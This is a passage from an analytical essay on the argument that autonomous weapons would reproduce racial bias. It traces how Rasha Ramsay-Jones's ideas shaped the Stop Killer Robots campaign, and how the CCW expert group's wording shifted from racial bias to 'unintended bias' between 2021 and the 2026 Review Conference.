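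A more ambitious objection is that machines might discriminate less than soldiers do. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has long argued that robots could eventually spare more civilians than human troops do. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure, and it feels no fear or desire for revenge. Prejudice often shows in split-second judgements of threat. In his chapter on human control in Hunt's kit, Noel Sharkey unintentionally supports Arkin's case by warning that people reasoning quickly might decide that men loading rakes onto a truck are loading rifles. Sharkey wants commanders to have time to deliberate, but his example also shows how poor human judgement can be, as does the record of racist police killings that Chengeta cites.

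Human Rights Watch replies that human operators can learn to check their biases and can be held accountable for them. Chengeta and Ramsay-Jones both complain that officers who kill people of colour often go unpunished, which weakens the claim about accountability. Acheson (2025), in *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI*, argues that AI amplifies human bias as well as copying it. Bode adds that people make judgements at every stage, from labelling the data to acting on the results, so a machine is not a neutral alternative to human judgement.

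Ramsay-Jones's point about scale seems a better reply, since a faulty program would endanger far more people than one prejudiced soldier. Some soldiers also refuse unlawful orders, which a weapon would do only if its designers had provided for it. But a correction would reach as many weapons as a fault. Arkin's claim is empirical, and testing it would require comparing a weapon with soldiers on the same task, group by group. None of the critics here cites such a comparison, so they have given reasons to doubt his claim but have not refuted it.

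Many autonomous weapons attack only objects, and for some of them the charge of racial bias hardly makes sense. Israel's Iron Dome and the American Phalanx gun, for example, shoot down incoming missiles and other projectiles, whose speed and path don't indicate the race of the people who launched them. *Increasing complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, describes such systems as having fixed and fairly simple target profiles.

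Bias can also affect weapons that target objects. Participants in SIPRI's workshop discussed a weapon that looks for temporary command centres. A building becomes a command centre because of what people do there, so a system that doesn't account for local religious customs might mistake worshippers for fighters. Most of the experts SIPRI consulted would therefore limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as weapons stores, and keep the weapons out of populated areas. These limits are sensible, and they mean that the argument from bias strongly supports restrictions on weapons that target people but gives very little support to a ban on missile defence.

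A final objection is that if the problem with these weapons is bias, an unbiased weapon should be acceptable. This objection is fair, and better evidence would not answer it. In the invented example, engineers could equalize the error rates by making the weapon more dangerous to group A. The weapon that fires at every warm body might also pass a test for racial bias.

Opponents of the weapons can answer only with arguments that don't depend on biased software. Human Rights Watch argues that even a weapon that never made an error would violate human dignity, because it would reduce people to data and kill them without understanding the value of a life. Ramsay-Jones claims that automated violence would widen the gap in power between racial groups, which could happen even if the software made no more mistakes about one group than another. Both replies may be right, but neither follows from the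 error rates of a face classifier or a court's risk score, so a campaigner who uses them has to defend them separately.

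## What did the Campaign and diplomats do with these ideas?

The Campaign took up much of what Ramsay-Jones wrote, including her criticism of campaigners. Diplomats in Geneva gradually accepted that bias was a problem with autonomous weapons, but they dropped an early reference to race and gender. There is good evidence that she influenced the Campaign, but very little that she influenced governments.

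### Inside the Campaign

The Campaign's Steering Committee set up a Working Group on Intersectionality in 2020. According to SGI's *Taking an Intersectional Approach to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2020), the group first met officially in August. Its main task was to advise the committee on making the Campaign more diverse and on taking an intersectional approach to its work. The Campaign invited Ramsay-Jones, Thompson Chengeta and Wanda Muñoz to found the group because they had already worked on these issues. Muñoz came from SEHLAC, a network on human security in Latin America and the Caribbean.

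This is very close to what Ramsay-Jones had asked for at the end of her chapter, and the invitation shows that colleagues valued her work. But the chapter may not have led to the group. SGI says only that the group formed "earlier this year", which could mean before the handbook came out in February. The murder of George Floyd that May also made many campaigners look harder at their own organisations. SGI wrote its article a month after the first meeting, so it is evidence of what the group meant to do rather than what it changed.

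The clearest traces of the chapter are on the Campaign's web page about race. There, Stop Killer Robots argues that racism operates at every stage from design to regulation, that predictive policing feeds biased databases, and that AI could amplify discrimination "to an unprecedented scale", a phrase Ramsay-Jones had used. It also acknowledges "our own failures to address systemic racism", the kind of self-criticism she wanted. The page does not name her.

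In some ways the Campaign's web page is better than the chapter. It leaves out Ramsay-Jones's statistics, including her mistakes about face recognition and the London carnival. The Campaign attributes facial recognition errors to unbalanced training data, which is a more likely cause than the race of the programmers. Ramsay-Jones used the history of gynaecology to argue that people of colour bear the harms of new technology. The Campaign instead writes that colonial powers tested and deployed weapons in the countries they colonised, and that Black, Indigenous and other marginalised communities suffered most from landmines, cluster bombs and nuclear weapons. The history of weapons is a much closer comparison, though the Campaign gives no figures.

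The Campaign also asks for a future treaty to support "an intersectional approach", which Ramsay-Jones does not ask for in the chapter. The Campaign doesn't explain what such a treaty clause would require a government to do.

Farah Bogani of Stop Killer Robots drafted the Campaign's *Civil Society Statement on Race and Intersectionality in Humanitarian Disarmament* with input from Ramsay-Jones and three Campaign colleagues. Bogani delivered it on 8 October 2021 to the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. The statement had 84 listed supporters that day and 99 two weeks later, including Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch.

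Only one sentence of the statement concerns autonomous weapons. Bogani also spoke about drone strikes, nuclear tests that displaced Pacific Islanders, and the care of people disabled by landmines. She called the lack of a deliberate anti-racist approach to disarmament "a monumental oversight" and asked whose voices were missing, as Ramsay-Jones had asked campaigners to do. The statement extended the ideas well beyond autonomous weapons and won them a lot of support from other organisations. But Bogani proposed no rule, so diplomats had nothing specific to negotiate.

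The Campaign later added the theme of "digital dehumanisation", its term for how technology can reduce the value placed on human beings. Laura Varella coordinates Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF). In *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line*, Varella (2026) connects the phrase with the use of AI in Iran and Gaza, and in border control and policing.

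Digital dehumanisation, like Human Rights Watch's argument from dignity, applies even to a weapon that treats every group alike. But the Campaign did not replace the argument about race with this theme. In November 2026, the website carrying Stop Killer Robots' *RevCon Press release Sat 21st* still listed race and digital dehumanisation as separate issues.

### Race in the 2021 draft

States were discussing bias in Geneva before Ramsay-Jones's chapter appeared. Chengeta writes in his Chatham House essay that a paragraph on bias was deleted from a GGE text in 2019. The Campaign's original handbook, from the same year, had a chapter on gender and bias. So a diplomat who raised the subject after 2020 may not have got the idea from her.

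In August 2021, the GGE discussed a paper by its Chair with draft recommendations for regulating autonomous weapons. The Chair wrote that data sets "can perpetuate or amplify social biases, including gender and racial bias", with implications for compliance with international law. Acheson (2021) quotes this passage from the paper in *Disrupting denialism*.

Thirteen delegations supported this paragraph: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland, Mexico, Palestine, Panama, Peru, the Philippines, South Africa, Switzerland and Venezuela. The International Committee of the Red Cross and the Campaign also supported it. Seven more delegations, including Costa Rica, New Zealand and Sierra Leone, had raised similar concerns the week before.

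India, Russia and the United States opposed any mention of bias in the paper. They argued that there was too little information and that the group needed to discuss the issue further. India added that correct programming could "remove any biases". Australia, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom accepted that biased data might be a concern in some circumstances, but wanted more study and softer wording.

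Acheson, writing for WILPF in support of a ban, calls these objections denialism. That seems unfair to the claim about evidence, because there was little research on bias in military systems then and there still is. India's claim was far too confident, since programmers cannot remove a bias that nobody has noticed or that their superiors consider sound judgement.

Palestine gave the best reply to the call for more research, asking whether the states that wanted to wait for studies would also stop developing the weapons until the studies were ready. Not knowing how biased a weapon would be is at least as good a reason to delay the weapon as to delay a rule about it. Palestine also pointed out that victims of biased data in other fields may be able to seek justice, but someone killed by a weapon cannot. Ramsay-Jones had made a related point about accountability, though a delegate could easily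 have thought of this one independently.

It is unclear whether any of this resulted from Ramsay-Jones's work, which was a small part of the material on bias available to delegates by then. Acheson's article lists papers on gender and racism from the Campaign, feminist analyses from WILPF, and a report on algorithmic bias from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research. It also lists a Twitter thread in which Muñoz had collected studies and news reports about biased technology for delegates. Acheson does not report any delegation citing Ramsay-Jones's work.

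Muñoz's thread is the best evidence of a link between the working group and the diplomats. Her network, SEHLAC, also spoke about bias at the session, and ten of the twenty delegations that raised or supported the issue were from Latin America. This suggests that Muñoz influenced those governments, though they may have reached the same view without her. It is not evidence that Ramsay-Jones influenced them.

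### From racial bias to unintended bias

By 2023, the GGE's conclusions no longer mentioned race. That May, the Chair's draft report referred briefly to "unintended bias" and to automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too readily. The Philippines asked for a clearer reference to racial and gender bias. Canada wanted the report to mention ethnicity, gender, age and disability. Costa Rica, Panama and Mexico agreed, and Mexico wanted states to prevent algorithmic bias, not just mitigate it.

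The next day's draft still did not mention race. In the final report, states settled on measures to "reduce unintended bias in artificial intelligence capabilities" and to reduce automation bias in the people who operate the weapons.

The word "unintended" leaves out deliberate bias, such as a target profile that treats men of a certain age as fighters. Acheson had warned in 2021 that people could deliberately program systems with discriminatory criteria. The law of war would still forbid attacks on civilians selected in this way, but the paragraph on bias would give a critic of such a profile little support.

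General wording is useful because any list of characteristics may leave someone out, while a short reference to bias can cover race, disability and region alike. But a government can then claim to have dealt with "bias" after checking only the weapon's overall error rate. If the text mentioned race, sex and disability, governments would find it harder to justify a test that did not compare error rates by those characteristics.

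Some states continued to raise bias in autonomous weapons. In March 2024, Canada, Costa Rica, Germany, Ireland, Mexico and Panama submitted a working paper called "Addressing Bias in Autonomous Weapons", which is included in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. Four of the six had spoken about bias in 2021, and Canada had done so in 2023. InterAgency Institute's *Human control, bias and risk* (2025), a Campaign-funded study of transcripts from that year's sessions, found deadlocks on how to apply the concepts of bias, risk and human control.

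The deadlock had eased somewhat by the 18 December 2025 draft of the *Rolling text* (2025) from the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Under this draft, states should "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, unintended bias", with biased data sets given as an example. A separate point applied the same wording to automation bias. The text now included "prevent", the word Mexico had wanted in 2023, but did not mention race, gender or disability. Both points used "should" and were explicitly additional to states' legal obligations, so a state that ignored them would not break any rule.

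Another recommendation in the same draft was that states restrict the weapons to "military objects". This could have done more to protect people from biased targeting. If the phrase excludes people, the restriction would rule out the attacks in which racial bias is most likely to matter, without requiring anyone to measure the bias.

Whatever its wording on bias, the draft would also do little about weapons that police use in peacetime, because the CCW deals with armed conflict. But Ramsay-Jones took most of her evidence from policing and the courts, and the Campaign's web page warns about police and border forces as well as armies.

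### The 2026 report

The Campaign commented on the bias paragraph in Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement that Lauren Barnard delivered to the GGE on 4 March 2026. The Campaign asked for the paragraph to use the term "algorithmic bias" and for the measures to become legal requirements. It said that states could reduce bias but not eliminate it, and that racism, sexism and ableism would be "lethally reproduced and reinforced". It gave this as one key reason to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people.

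This conclusion is more precise than the 2020 chapter. Ramsay-Jones had applied the argument from bias to killer robots in general, although it has little relevance to missile defence systems. By 2026, the Campaign was using it to support a ban on anti-personnel weapons, where it is strongest. The statement also gives ableism as much weight as racism and sexism, which the chapter did not.

The GGE returned to the subject on 2 September, in the last week of its mandate. United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial automatic transcript, records the main positions. The United States objected that the two bias paragraphs were not tied to the use of the weapons or to international humanitarian law, the law that governs armed conflict. It wanted to delete "as much as possible" and also "prevent", which it considered redundant beside "mitigate".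 It proposed that the paragraphs cover only unintended bias that might increase the risk that a weapon would "identify, select, and engage civilians or civilian objects".

The American wording usefully specified a harm and would have directed attention to mistakes that get the wrong people killed, but it was narrower than the Chair's text. It might not have covered software that fails to notice a civilian wheelchair user near a legitimate target, because the weapon has not selected the civilian. It would also have dropped the word that Mexico had fought for.

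India now supported both paragraphs and said they contained "very important concepts". Turkey had no difficulty with them, because the measures were only recommendations and "as much as possible" reflected that nobody could guarantee success. In its opening comments that day, Russia objected to several other paragraphs but not to these.

India, Russia and the United States all opposed a reference to bias in 2021. They later became more willing to accept one, but by then the text had changed. The earlier paragraph said that algorithms could amplify racial and gender bias, while the two new paragraphs recommended technical precautions against bias in general. India may have changed its mind about the problem or found the new wording harmless. India, Turkey and the United States did not mention race or gender in their comments on the new paragraphs. The Campaign did, and it again asked for a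 ban on weapons that target people.

The Chair circulated a revised draft on 3 September. He mentioned no changes to the bias paragraphs when he went through his main changes that session, according to the United Nations transcript. Armenia then welcomed the draft's safeguards on "reliability and bias". The group adopted its report by consensus the next day, after further negotiation. Austria later complained that paragraphs had been deleted and that a few delegations had made last-minute changes, according to the transcript in United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The 3 September draft is therefore good evidence that a paragraph on bias survived, but not of its exact words. Campaigners can quote the wording from the adopted report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

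The reach of the recommendations depends partly on what counts as an autonomous weapon. The report's definition covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can select and attack a target. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari argues that, read literally, this may include parts of a network that merely could contribute to an attack. A program that analyses surveillance data might then count as part of the weapon. That would help anyone worried about bias, because prejudice can enter through such a program long before a drone takes off. But Sari is unsure whether states intended this, and he expects the question to come up again.

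Turkey stated for the record that the elements in the report create no new legal obligations, according to the United Nations transcript for 4 September. Human Rights Watch was more hopeful, writing in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report understated the group's progress but was still a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

### The November conference

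The CCW's Review Conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to develop new rules within two years, according to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters story in The News International. About 100 countries wanted the rules to be legally binding. The United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, and the conference did not decide whether the rules would be binding. Nicole van Rooijen, the Campaign's executive director, said that delaying a binding treaty "puts civilians and humanity at risk".

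Governments can still turn the recommendation on bias into an obligation, leave it as advice or drop it. States that want to restore the reference to race will need the agreement of all 128 parties, including the three that opposed it in 2021. Some observers want to move the talks to a forum where no single state can block a text. Stronger wording on race would be easier to adopt there, but the states most likely to build the weapons could refuse to sign.
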